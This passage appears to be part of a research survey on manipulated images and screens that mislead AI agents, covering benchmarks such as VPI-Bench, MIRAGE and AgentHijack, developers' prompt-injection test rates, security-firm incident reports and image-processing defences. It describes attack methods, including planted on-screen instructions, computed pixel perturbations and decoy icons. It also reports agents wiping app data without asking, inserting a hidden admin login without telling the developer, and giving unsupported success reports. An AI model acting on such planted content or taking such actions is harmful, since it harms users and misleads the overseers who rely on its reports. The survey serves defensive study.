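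Researchers could test this by gradually reducing the influence of the text in a complete model and asking open questions at each step. They would record the answer's probability and whether the model mentioned both the object and the word. They could also train a probe on the language model's internal state to detect the conflict between the two. If the probe succeeded while the answers stayed unqualified, the model would have the information it needed to express doubt but would not be using it. If the probe failed, training the model to express doubt would probably not help unless the training also changed how it processes the image.

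## Simulated tests of agents that read screens

A chat model that misjudges a picture gives a wrong answer, but an agent also acts on its answer, and the action determines which screen it reads next. Researchers test agents on copies of websites, phone screenshots and sandboxed computers, where deleting a file harms no one.

Most of these tests count unwanted actions, but the same action can follow from three different failures. The agent may misread the screen, believe a false claim on it, or obey an instruction someone planted there. Some tests merge these failures. For example, *Don't Click That* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive interfaces, gives a single figure for agents that click a deceptive target and agents that follow a deceptive instruction. Agents also misread screens that nobody has tampered with. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026) found that misunderstanding the state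 of the screen was the main failure on one of three standard benchmarks.

### From a false reading to a wrong action

Zhang, Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Hallucination as Exploit*, describe how a misreading leads to an action. They call a fact "action-critical" if changing it would change whether the right decision is to allow an action, block it or ask the user. Whether an invoice is unpaid is action-critical for paying it, but the colour of the supplier's logo is not. The danger arises when the surrounding software accepts the agent's own statement as evidence of such a fact. If it accepts "this is the supplier's official site" as grounds for a payment, a false reading can authorise that payment even if no one has planted a command.

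Zhang, Zheng and Yang measured how often unsupported claims about action-critical facts led to an unsafe action. In an audit of 500 tasks planned by GPT-5.4, the rate was 100% for agents with no safeguard and 49.6% for agents with a safety instruction in the prompt. The design nearly guarantees the 100% rate, since nothing checked the claims before the unprotected agents acted on them. The 49.6% rate is more informative because it means the instruction kept only about half of these claims from leading to an unsafe action.

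Misreading an unpaid invoice as paid leads to inaction instead, so a test that counts only unsafe actions would record a clean run.

In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how often an attack succeeded at each stage, from the model's output to the change on the computer. They computed an image for a web page that was meant to make the agent's model write a particular terminal command during a harmless task. Across 600 cases and five open models, the model produced the target text in 84.5% of cases, the agent's software accepted it as the action the attacker intended in 47.0%, and the computer changed as intended in 20.3%. These conditions favoured the attack, because the attacker had full access to each model and the image stayed in the same place on the page.

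The later stages stopped many commands but would offer less protection against a false report, because a command needs the right format and the right window, while a claim such as "the invoice is paid" only has to appear in the agent's reply. In some successful attacks, the agent ran the planted command and then resumed the user's task, so a user who found the task finished would have little reason to look further.

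### Whether later steps correct the error

Later screens give an agent a chance to notice a mistake. *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?* is the most direct test of whether it does. The researchers left the screenshots intact and falsified the text description of the page that accompanied them, so the experiment tests the effects of a false belief, whatever its source.

The models could usually read the screen. Given only the screenshot, GPT-5.4 correctly reported 93% of the values it was asked about. When the screenshot came with false text, it adopted the false value in 51% of the cases it had read correctly. Two people given the same screenshots and text followed the text only 3% of the time. The false beliefs also affected actions. In a task with 120 conflicts, GPT-5.4 clicked the wrong element 65% of the time when its stated belief matched the false text and 26% when it matched the screen.

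The researchers then ran short browser tasks of up to six clicks with three open models. With accurate text throughout, the models completed 77% to 86% of the tasks. In the main test, only the text at the first step was false. On tasks that normally took one click, the models recovered 41% to 63% of the time, because the next screen revealed the error. On tasks that normally took two or more clicks, they recovered at most 3% of the time after a first step based on the false text.

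The tasks explain part of this result. There were only 62 for each model, and a wrong click could be impossible to undo. An office agent that opened the wrong invoice could return to the list, but only if it suspected a mistake, and accurate later screens were not enough to make these models suspect one.

A simple calculation gives an idea of how much recovery matters. Suppose an agent misreads a share p of its screenshots, recovers from a share r of those errors, and fails if it doesn't recover. If the errors are independent, then over n screenshots:

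chance of failure = 1 − (1 − p × (1 − r))ⁿ

If an agent has a 2% chance of error at each of 20 steps, it fails 18% of the time when it recovers from half its errors and 32% when it recovers from 3%. These figures understate the problem with an altered screen because the errors it causes are not independent. A false banner that stays on the page will appear in every new screenshot, so the agent may only confirm its mistake by looking again.

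*Hijacking JARVIS* (2025) describes an agent that opened a phone app and encountered a planted message that read "Your task is infeasible". The agent went beyond this claim and wrongly concluded that the app was corrupted, then tried to fix it by permanently clearing the app's data without asking the user. The message contained no instruction to delete anything, so this is a clear case of an agent believing a false claim, though it is only one case.

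### VPI-Bench and planted instructions

The best-known benchmark in this area, *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025), tests whether agents obey instructions planted on the screen. It has 306 test cases built on imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, a messaging service and an email client. In each case, a user gives the agent an ordinary task, and a pop-up, message or email on the screen contains instructions for a different one, such as finding a file with bank details and copying them into a form. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the second task.

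The study first appeared in June 2025, and a later version added GPT-5. It covers computer-use agents, which control a whole machine, including its files, and browser agents, which work only on websites. The table shows the share of cases in which the agent completed the attacker's task.

| Platform | Claude Sonnet 3.5, computer-use | Claude Sonnet 3.7, computer-use | Claude Sonnet 3.7, browser | GPT-5, browser |
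|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 4% | 32% | 100% | 97% |
| Booking.com | 12% | 37% | 98% | 84% |
| BBC News | 0% | 17% | 97% | 97% |
| Messenger | 51% | 46% | 17% | 77% |
| Email | 45% | 37% | 37% | 50% |

The highest rates were 51% for computer-use agents and 100% for browser agents. The browser agents could also read the planted text in the page's code, so the 100% figure doesn't measure the effect of images alone. All of these models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

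The instructions worked better when they resembled the user's task. In the email tests, the agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the attacker's task 97% of the time when the user had asked it to reply to messages, and 17% of the time when the user had asked for a summary. Replying already involves writing and sending messages, so sending another may seem like part of the task. By the same logic, an instruction to report an invoice as paid could work on an agent whose task is to report the status of invoices, though Cao and colleagues did not test an instruction of that kind.

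Anthropic's computer-use system was trained to resist planted instructions and had an additional protective layer, which the browser agents lacked. Cao and colleagues attribute the computer-use agents' lower attack success rates to these protections. The results for Sonnet 3.7, which ran in both settings, support this on the three sites with pop-ups. But on Messenger the attack succeeded more often against the computer-use agent (46%) than against the browser agent (17%), and on email the rates were the same. The two settings also used different test cases and tools, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the defences.

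A warning in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the agent, lowered the attack's success rate for some combinations of model and platform and raised it for others. Showing the planted text later in the task made Sonnet 3.5 more vulnerable and Sonnet 3.7 less vulnerable.

Cao and colleagues also recorded whether the computer-use agents recognised the attack, which is the closest the benchmark comes to measuring doubt. On BBC News, Sonnet 3.5 attempted the attacker's task in 1% of cases and identified the attack in about two thirds. In the remaining third, it left the task alone without showing that it had noticed the attack, so a low attack success rate doesn't mean that the agent would have warned its user. On email, both models recognised fewer than 16% of the attacks.

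### Lures in ordinary phone content

*MIRAGE* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026), unrelated to the similarly named study of missing images, puts misleading text where users normally write, such as in reviews, comments and profiles. An image editor renders the text in the app's own style, so it looks less out of place than a pop-up full of instructions. The benchmark has 1,111 altered screenshots from ten mobile apps and eleven attack aims, including making the agent wait, swipe, follow an account or end its task early.

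The five agents took the attacker's intended action in 23.0% to 30.2% of cases. The rate depended more on the attacker's aim than on the model. Attempts to make the agent wait or follow a procedural cue worked best, and GPT-4o mini waited in 88% of the relevant cases. Attempts to redirect a tap or end the task succeeded 17% to 26% of the time. Unusual actions, such as a long press, were the hardest to induce.

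These results combine different kinds of failure. A review that tells the agent to add a product to the cart tests whether the agent obeys instructions. A line such as "please wait…" could make the agent believe the page is still loading, in which case waiting would be sensible. The researchers' software rejected wording that read too much like a command, so many of the lures fall between a claim and an instruction.

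The benchmark also lacks a baseline with unaltered screens, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge. This matters because they deliberately gave the agents ambiguous tasks. Each screen had to have at least three reasonable places to tap, including every place where a lure might appear. An agent choosing at random among three would tap the lure a third of the time, which is higher than the rates for redirected taps. Some of the taps counted as redirected may therefore be ones the agent would have made anyway. The 88% rate for waiting is more convincing, since an agent looking at a finished page would rarely have a reason to wait.

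Realism did not predict success. On 200 of the screenshots, a language model's realism ratings had a correlation of −0.03 with the share of agents that the attack misled. This is a weak test because most of the ratings were near the top of the scale and agreed only loosely with people's. A comparison with an older attack, AgentHazard, supports the same conclusion. Human raters found its screens less realistic (2.52 out of 5, against 3.02), yet it succeeded 5 to 21 percentage points more often on the three apps that both studies covered. Appearance plausibly matters less to an agent than to a person, since the agent may rely on the text's meaning and largely ignore its font.

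Guo and colleagues also asked a separate model, Qwen3-VL-8B, whether each screen was authentic. It flagged 58.7% of the altered screens, but also 36.5% of the genuine ones. Counting only verdicts with a stated confidence of at least 0.95 hardly helped, because the model still wrongly flagged a third of the genuine screens.

### Attacks on pages that keep changing

When a computed perturbation makes an agent open a web address, the pixels lead the model more or less directly to that action, as VMA led chat models to output fixed sentences. The perturbation contains no readable text, so the agent has not obeyed an instruction in the usual sense, and it need not have formed a false belief about the page. *AgentHijack* also belongs in this group.

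Many such attacks assume that the picture will appear in roughly the same place and surroundings as when the attacker computed it. On a real shopping site, the products, advertisements and layout change between visits. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested attacks under these conditions in *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments*. In their scenario, an ordinary user uploads a picture to a site without knowing where it will appear or what the agent's task will be.

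Their own attack, Chameleon, trains the picture on thousands of simulated pages with different contents and positions. It minimises

loss = loss for the target action + 0.3 × (attention outside the picture ÷ attention inside it)

The second term shifts the model's attention from the rest of the page to the uploaded picture. This resembles the method that made attacks on chat models carry over to new questions. The table shows average success rates across imitations of six websites, taken from a revised version of the study published in October 2026.

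| Model | No page context (PGD) | A few varied pages (MIP) | Chameleon |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-7B | 3.9% | 5.8% | 26.2% |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 5.3% | 6.8% | 32.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 4.6% | 8.6% | 16.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 6.4% | 11.1% | 50.1% |

The older methods mostly failed once the page changed, so success rates from fixed screenshots can greatly overstate the danger on a live site. The new method's success rates are conservative, because the agent's output had to match the target exactly. Most of the improvement came from training on varied pages. For OS-Atlas, replacing the simulated pages with 100 hand-collected pages halved the success rate, while removing the attention term lowered it by less than five points.

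The attack still needed full access to the model and a perturbation budget of 32/255. It transferred partly between models derived from Qwen2-VL, with success rates of 14% and 19% in two of the tests, but never between those models and LLaVA. These experiments therefore give little reason to expect a picture computed on one open model to control an unrelated commercial agent. Attacks that change what a picture appears to depict, by contrast, often transfer.

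Zhang, Li and colleagues tried three defences. Telling LLaVA to ignore malicious instructions lowered the attack's success rate on one site only from 60.8% to 60.2%, which is unsurprising because the images contain no written instructions to ignore. Having another model check each action lowered the rate for OS-Atlas on another site from 43.8% to 36.4%, but also blocked some legitimate actions. Adding random noise of up to 8/255 lowered the rate for LLaVA from 60.8% to 11.8%, but visibly degraded the pictures. The researchers did not report testing this defence against an attack that accounted for the noise when it was computed, the kind of attack that defeated randomised smoothing in the confidence experiments.

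One agent also ran freely in a browser. It opened the requested playlist when the page held the original picture, and went straight to the attacker's site when the page held the altered one. The attack can therefore work in a continuous run, but a single demonstration is not enough to estimate how often an agent would notice it was on the wrong page and go back.

### Decoy icons

The closest test of misreading is in *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?* (2026). Yang, Jin and colleagues added real but harmless icons to 885 screenshots as decoys, then asked agents to click a particular element. The decoys contained no commands or written claims, and they could not cover the target or look too much like it. An agent failed if it clicked outside the target, and the researchers separately counted clicks on a decoy.

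A language model chose the icons and their positions over five rounds of three attempts each, keeping the most promising additions from one round to the next. The control used randomly chosen icons in random positions. The table includes only screens on which the agent had clicked correctly before the icons were added.

| Agent | Missed, random icons | Missed, chosen icons, first round | Missed, chosen icons, five rounds | Clicked a decoy, five rounds |
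|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3% | 7% | 22% | 15% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 8% | 13% | 33% | 24% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 23% | 24% | 52% | 23% |

*The figures for random icons use a similar total number of icons to the five rounds.*

An attack counted as a success if it caused one miss in up to 15 attempts, so 22% is not the chance that a single altered screen would mislead Claude. Random icons had a similar number of attempts but caused far fewer errors, so the choice and position of the decoys clearly mattered. Icons selected by testing on UI-TARS worked about as well on other models as icons selected by testing on GUI-Owl. The weakness therefore seems to come more from ambiguities in the screens that are difficult for many models than from the quirks of one network.

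In further attempts on screens where UI-TARS had already failed once, it missed the target 58% of the time whether the added icons were chosen or random, so these screens were probably difficult to begin with. It clicked an added icon in 23% of the attempts with chosen icons, but in less than 1% of those with random ones. Clutter alone may cause misses, but it rarely led UI-TARS to click the added icons.

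The attacker in this experiment could edit any part of the screenshot, including toolbars, and knew exactly what the agent was looking for. Someone who controls one advertisement or message has much less freedom. Some of the decoys might fool a person too. The experiment also ends after one click, so it doesn't test whether the agent would notice its mistake.

In office work, the screen that follows a mistake could make it harder to detect. Suppose a decoy leads the agent to open the wrong invoice, and that invoice has been paid. The agent reads "paid" correctly, with good reason to be confident, and then tells the user that the invoice they asked about has been paid. Checking the agent's reading of the final screenshot would miss the error unless the check also confirmed the invoice number.

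### Confidence, requests for help and false success

Published measurements of how confident agents are when screens are manipulated are hard to find, and none of the attack experiments described here reports whether the agent became more or less sure. *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?* asked models for a confidence score with every answer, but its main results use only the answers. It also asked the models which source each answer came from. When the most capable model followed the false text, it never said its answer came from the pixels, so asking an agent for its source might reveal some errors that its tone would not.

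Work on ordinary screens has progressed further, though *Enhancing Trustworthy GUI Grounding via Self-Critiqued Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still described confidence as underexplored in these agents. It trains a model to state its confidence along with each click. *How Many Pixels Is a Digit Worth?* (2026) estimates uncertainty from the coordinates the model writes. Uncertainty about a hundreds digit matters more than uncertainty about a ones digit, because writing 418 instead of 412 barely moves a click, while writing 812 could select a different button.

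*SafeGround* (2026) uses such estimates to set a threshold for accepting clicks, with a statistical guarantee that limits the share of accepted clicks that are wrong. Such a guarantee normally requires the screens used to set the threshold to resemble those the agent will encounter, and an attacker can deliberately choose a screen that doesn't. *How Many Pixels Is a Digit Worth?* recommends recalibrating when conditions change, but an office cannot do that for a single altered page it doesn't know about.

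*RealGUINoise* (2026) tested seven agents with 42 kinds of realistic interface noise. The noise reduced success, increased unsafe behaviour and changed the steps agents took even when they completed the task, so the final result alone does not show every effect. Such noise would be a suitable control in a study of how attacks affect agents' confidence.

*VeriOS* (2025) studies when an agent should question the user instead of continuing. It uses 622 screenshots, about 60% of which show untrustworthy situations. These situations include ambiguous instructions as well as problems on the screen, so an agent that asks for help has not necessarily detected a falsehood. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of manipulative interface designs, found that some agents noted a risk in their reasoning but carried on because avoiding it would have taken extra steps. Such an agent's final report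 could sound certain even though its earlier reasoning expressed doubt.

False reports of success are the least studied of the three. *MIRAGE* includes attempts to make an agent end its task early, but it scores the action, not what the agent would then tell the user. *EVIDENT* (2026) examines the agent's report more directly, though without an attacker. It has 220 tasks on real websites, each with a list of the information an agent must check to justify its answer. The researchers found a substantial gap between answers that looked successful and answers supported by what the agent had actually seen. An agent could give the right status for an invoice without opening it, and most success rates would count that as correct.

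## Deployed products: demonstrations, incidents and developers' tests

Simulations and laboratory tests don't show how often misleading images cause trouble in products people already use. Researchers, developers, fact-checkers and security companies have published evidence about this, covering ordinary errors, staged demonstrations and real attacks. These are easy to confuse because the user may see the same wrong answer in each case.

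### Product pictures that change a recommendation

Online sellers usually supply their own product pictures, so a dishonest seller controls part of a shopping agent's input. Zhang and colleagues used altered images to make commercial models misidentify people and medicines. They also tested whether such images could change buying advice.

In one test, models compared a $50 watch with a $440 Casio G-Shock, and all of them recommended the G-Shock. The researchers then altered the picture of the cheaper watch so that its embedding resembled that of a Rolex Submariner, which sells for about $10,000. After the change, every model recommended the cheaper watch.

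Unlike the experiment with historical photographs, this one shows what the models recommended before the alteration. But it used only one pair of watches, so the result was consistent across models but wasn't tested on other products. Like the photograph experiment, it lacks a control image altered to match something neutral. Recommendations are also partly a matter of taste, and a shopper could have good reasons to choose a $50 watch. The test is therefore better evidence that the altered picture changed the models' judgement than that it made them state a falsehood.

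The same method can damage a competitor. All six models initially preferred an Apple Watch ($400) to a Samsung Galaxy Watch ($280). After the researchers altered the Apple Watch's picture to match a toy candy watch, most switched to the Samsung. The perturbation budget was only 4/255. At that budget, altered portraits almost never made a model misidentify the subject as the person the attacker had chosen. A comparison may be easier to influence because the altered product only has to seem somewhat worse than its rival.

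Sometimes the model's answer revealed the attack. After the researchers altered a picture of worn-out, unbranded shoes to match Nike Air Jordans, Grok recommended the shoes over new ones but called them Air Jordans, an error that a buyer looking at the shoes would probably notice.

An agent that checked its reading of an image with a reverse image search could find results that seem to confirm its mistake. When Zhang and colleagues altered a photograph of Donald Trump to match Elon Musk, Google's reverse image search returned results about Musk.

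### ChatGPT Atlas and the candy watch

Zhang and colleagues also tested ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser agent. They took a screenshot of Amazon's top results for "smart watch" and replaced one product's picture with a picture of a candy watch, altered to match an Apple Watch. In the published exchange, the user asked which of the first three watches to buy as a luxury watch and told Atlas to answer only "left", "middle" or "right". Atlas chose the candy watch and added that it looked "more premium than the other two". The reply contained no expression of doubt that the product was a real watch.

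This is one demonstration on a prepared screenshot. Atlas didn't come across the picture while browsing a live site, and it didn't buy anything. A shop may also resize and compress the pictures that sellers upload, which could weaken the perturbation.

The researchers describe replacing only the picture, so the surrounding text presumably still described a genuine smartwatch. In an honest listing for a candy watch, the text would contradict the altered picture. A dishonest seller could also write a false title, but then it would be unclear how much the picture added. The more realistic risk is probably a poor watch that looks like a better one, because the title could be accurate without revealing the difference.

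### Developers' tests measure obedience

The attack rates that developers publish for their agents are mostly for prompt injection. Anthropic divides its tests into outside attempts to break the system, a live bug bounty, and separate tests of coding, computer use and browser use. In its browser test of Claude Opus 4.5, an automated attacker combined techniques known to work and had 100 attempts in each test environment.

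The table gives some rates published in 2026. The figures for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat, those for the later Claude models from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, and the one for GPT-5.6 from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

| Model and date | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Graphical screens, one attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% |
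| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Graphical screens, 200 attempts, no safeguards | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Graphical screens, 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, May | Test by the security firm Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, July | The same test, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, July | Browser, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | Instructions in content that agents process, average | 3.77% |

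The tests differ too much to rank Anthropic's models against OpenAI's. The success rates also depend heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. If each attempt on Opus 4.6 had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would have a 79% chance of succeeding within eight attempts. The measured rate was no higher than that after 200 attempts, so some scenarios were probably much harder to attack than others. The safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate by about a quarter.

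Opus 5's result is a large improvement but does not prove immunity. If 2.3% of such scenarios were vulnerable, a sample of 129 would contain no successful attack about 5% of the time.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the card. Anthropic ran the agent tests on Opus 5.5 without the additional safeguards it uses in production. However, it also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow at least some kinds of malicious instruction.

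OpenAI tested its three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna, with GPT-Red, an automated attacker it had trained through self-play. Direct attacks, in which the user tries to override higher-priority instructions, succeeded against Sol about 0.05% of the time. Instructions placed in web pages, emails, files and other material succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. These rates come from OpenAI's test environments and do not estimate the chance of a breach in normal use. A month later, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

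A VentureBeat comparison covering documents up to late May 2026 found no published prompt injection results for Google's Gemini 3 models. It found that Anthropic had published such results for four kinds of agent setting and OpenAI for one.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. The table describes earlier models.

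These tests count how often a model obeys a planted instruction, so none of them would record a failure if an agent accepted a forged PAID stamp as real. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both had low failure rates in the injection tests, yet photographs altered by Jia and colleagues fooled each of them more than half the time. The two kinds of test are not directly comparable, but resisting planted instructions evidently does not protect a model from misreading a picture.

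Developers test for some false statements, as OpenAI does with its missing charts, but that test doesn't include images designed to mislead. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers vision, prompt injection and hallucinations in separate sections, and an altered invoice would not fit neatly into any of them.

### Demonstrations with text hidden in pictures

In July 2026, the security company DeepKeep reported that instructions hidden in pictures could control several commercial models. *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* (Davison, 2026) describes a test in which a developer asked a model to add a simple information page to a website. The model followed instructions in a picture to also add a login system that would have given an attacker administrator access. It didn't mention the login system to the developer.

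DeepKeep reported that GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 were all vulnerable. It said success rates varied, but Davison's account gives no figures. DeepKeep also said the models followed instructions in pictures that they would have flagged and refused as ordinary text. It notified OpenAI and Anthropic. DeepKeep sells protection against such attacks and ran the demonstration itself, so its report shows that the attack is possible but not how common or reliable it is.

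*Researchers hid a prompt injection inside a PNG* (Sood, 2026) described similar research later that month, in which a picture could lead AI coding assistants to expose sensitive data.

In these cases the system is following instructions, so any falsehood is in its report to the user. A developer who reads that the information page is finished will assume that nothing else has changed. An office agent could similarly mislead its user by reporting the invoice's status correctly but omitting something else it had done.

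### Planted text on real websites

Security companies have also found websites that attackers had put online. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns that used such sites. In both, the attackers put text for AI agents in the page's code and hid it from human visitors, so neither campaign relied on an altered image.

The first campaign used fake software documentation to present a payment as a routine step in a programming task. Zscaler built its own agent with access to simulated payments, set no spending limit and tested it with 26 models. Four made the payment: two older Llama models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash.

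The second is more relevant to misleading screens because it planted a false claim. Its website imitated DeBank, a cryptocurrency portfolio tracker. The hidden text contained an instruction for models to rank the site first and a claim that it was DeBank's verified, official address. Zscaler asked the same 26 models which sites to trust.

| What the model had for comparison | Models that accepted the fake site |
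|---|---|
| The official DeBank site | None |
| Other sources, but not the official site | GPT-5.4 |
| Nothing else | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

No model accepted the fake site when it could compare it with the real one. Only one model accepted it in each of the other conditions, so the claim was not very persuasive even without that comparison. The hidden text combined a false claim with instructions, and the test can't show which of these affected the two models that accepted the site. Zscaler reports the models' verdicts but not how certain they were.

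Both websites are confirmed attempts to manipulate agents. Zscaler's report identifies no agent that made a payment outside Zscaler's own tests. The cryptocurrency wallet in the first campaign had received money, but in larger amounts than the site requested, and Zscaler suggests that the attacker may have used the wallet in earlier attacks.

A later summary made the evidence sound stronger. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, says that the campaigns caused financial losses. The entry carries a notice that it doesn't represent the OECD's official views. Anyone who counts attacks from an incident database without checking the original reports may count a successful sandbox test as a theft.

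Broader searches have found many crude attempts. Google searched Common Crawl, a public collection of billions of web pages, for known prompt injection techniques. According to the passages quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, most of what it found seemed to be experiments or pranks by individual website authors. Malicious attempts rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but this is a relative increase, so the number of pages could be small.

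Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Forcepoint did find the same injection templates on several domains, which it took as a sign of organised tooling.

Such scans also produce many false alarms. Google found that many apparent injections were examples in research papers, educational posts and security articles. Its scan used the text extracted from web pages, so it could not have detected image perturbations or words that appeared only inside a picture. Google left social media for a separate study.

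### Ordinary errors about fake pictures

Models also make false statements about images that nobody designed to deceive them. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, reported in August 2026 on a test it had begun in February. Before and after publishing a fact check, its reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models a neutral question about the claim.

Full Fact recorded 39 major errors in the first five months, more than 30 of them about pictures or videos. ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted a fake picture of a damaged aircraft window as real. ChatGPT mistook a video-game clip of a fighter jet being shot down for genuine footage of Israeli missile defences. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the opposite error when it dismissed genuine footage of a market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated.

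People had made or captioned many of these images to mislead others. But Full Fact found no sign that anyone had altered them to exploit a model, so the models' mistakes about them count as ordinary errors. The 39 errors can't be turned into an error rate, because the report doesn't give the number of questions the reporters asked. Some of the entries cover several models, and six describe mistakes made after the fact check was published.

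The companies raised reasonable objections to the method. Full Fact tested the models through their programming interfaces (APIs), which OpenAI said differs from the usual ChatGPT experience. OpenAI also pointed out that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the image or video files. A model that couldn't open a link may have answered without seeing the picture. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date and that its consumer website consistently debunked the claims when the company retested them. By then, however, the model could find fact checks online.

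Repeating the questions suggested how much the answers depended on such text. All the models that had accepted the aircraft picture corrected themselves after Full Fact published its article. When asked again about a fake Artemis II photograph of Earth, Grok and one Gemini model changed their answers and cited the fact check, but two other Gemini models didn't. The models that changed their answers had probably found a reliable account of the picture rather than learned to examine it better.

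Northern Times' *Fact check* reports that in an earlier Full Fact test, the AI overviews in Google Lens, a consumer image search tool, gave false or misleading accounts of at least 10 video clips. One overview placed a crowd on a beach in Dover without qualification, although the video appears to show Goa in India. Another described damaged aircraft as "possibly Russian" with no caveat about whether the picture was real, although it was almost certainly AI-generated.

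Google reproduced some of the errors and attributed them to the search results. By its account, the tool had found posts with matching pictures and false captions, and the overview repeated the captions. If so, the overview could have made the same errors even if it had read the picture perfectly. Zhang and colleagues did not test AI overviews, but their results for reverse image search suggest that an attacker could also alter a picture to influence which pages such a tool finds.

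The overviews for the same image changed from one search to the next, and an answer could sound certain even when a second search would have given a different one. Claude's verdicts on the altered historical photographs varied in the same way, so this kind of inconsistency is not evidence of an attack.

### Whether users notice or believe the answers

People appear to rely on these systems. The Star's *Hey chatbot, is this true?* (2025) describes social media users asking chatbots to verify claims during a four-day conflict between India and Pakistan and receiving more falsehoods. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) covers a test by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, which found that the rate at which chatbots spread false information had doubled in a year. Over the same period, developers had made the chatbots less likely to decline to answer and given them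 web access.

These reports show that users encounter confident errors, but not how many users believe those errors. The NewsGuard findings are also not specific to images. It is hard to find studies that show people an altered image with a model's false answer and then measure their beliefs.

Zhang and colleagues' success rates measure only the models' answers. The researchers expect attentive users to catch some attacks, but argue that fooling only some users could still be enough. This is plausible, but the harm depends heavily on how many users notice the attack and how many believe the answer. Suppose that 1,000 people ask about an altered picture and the model gives 600 of them the false answer. If 20% of those 600 notice something wrong and half of the remaining 480 believe the answer, the attack has misled 240 people. The published experiments provide an estimate only for how often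 the model gives the false answer.

A suitable study would randomly assign people to see the altered picture with the model's false answer, the same claim from an anonymous user, or no claim. Comparing the first two groups would show how much authority the AI system adds, which is central to Zhang and colleagues' argument. The researchers should measure belief before asking whether the picture looks manipulated, because that question could prompt people to look for noise they would otherwise miss.

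Warnings need the same kind of test. Google's overviews carried a note that AI responses may include mistakes, but Full Fact did not measure whether the note made readers more cautious. For an unattended agent, the test should examine what the software receiving its output accepts. If the office's payment system treats the agent's "paid" as final, the error takes effect even if no person believes it.

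### What the absence of recorded attacks can show

None of these reports documents a case in which someone altered the pixels of an image to deceive a deployed product for gain. How much this tells us depends on how likely such an attack would be to leave a public record. If each attack has an independent chance d of being recorded, the chance that N attacks leave no record at all is

chance of no record = (1 − d)ᴺ

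| Chance of recording each attack | 100 attacks | 1,000 attacks | 10,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

An empty record would be strong evidence against 1,000 attacks having happened if each had a 1% chance of being recorded, but very weak evidence if that chance were 0.01%.

An attack that changes an image's pixels probably has a low chance of being publicly reported. Someone has to notice the false answer, suspect the image, obtain the original file, show that the alteration caused the error, and publish the finding. A screenshot or compressed copy may no longer contain the full perturbation. Most people who noticed the false answer could explain it as an ordinary error, since models make so many about images. Text scans such as Google's cannot detect these attacks.

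Visible false text is easier to notice but may be classified differently. A company will probably treat a forged PAID stamp on an invoice as document fraud, even if the stamp deceived only its AI agent.

A lack of recorded incidents is much stronger evidence against large campaigns than against occasional attacks on chosen targets or dishonest sellers who gain a little from each sale. If altered pictures had caused heavy losses to thousands of identifiable customers, some would probably have complained, and investigators would have had many files to compare.

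It also doesn't show that products would resist an attack. Attackers may not have needed this method, since Zhang and colleagues note that simpler tricks often achieve the same result. For example, a seller can write a false description more easily than they can compute a perturbation.

The companies that run these products are better placed to look for attacks because they may still have the original images and the models' answers. Zhang and colleagues reported their findings to xAI, which operates Grok, on 3 February 2026 and offered to delay publication for two months, but received no response.

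## Tests of defences in the image and the model

An office can protect its agent by processing each image before the model reads it, or by using a model trained to be harder to mislead. Either can make the agent worse at reading ordinary images. For example, processing may remove small print along with an attacker's changes.

### Compression and resizing

JPEG compression discards fine detail that people hardly notice, and this detail can include much of a perturbation. In tests from *PDA* (2026), compressing attacked images raised a model's accuracy from 25% to 51% on one benchmark and from 45% to 68% on another. Adding the paper's own text-based defence raised accuracy further, to 61% and 77%.

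The benefit depends on how strongly the image is compressed. *PrivMark* (2026) perturbs photographs to stop models from revealing private information in them. The perturbations raised LLaVA-1.5's refusal rate from 2.8% to 72.7%. The table shows how much of this effect survived compression.

| Treatment of the altered image | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| None | 72.7% |
| Resized to 90% | 71.2% |
| Light JPEG compression (quality 90) | 44.8% |
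| Heavy JPEG compression (quality 50) | 23.7% |

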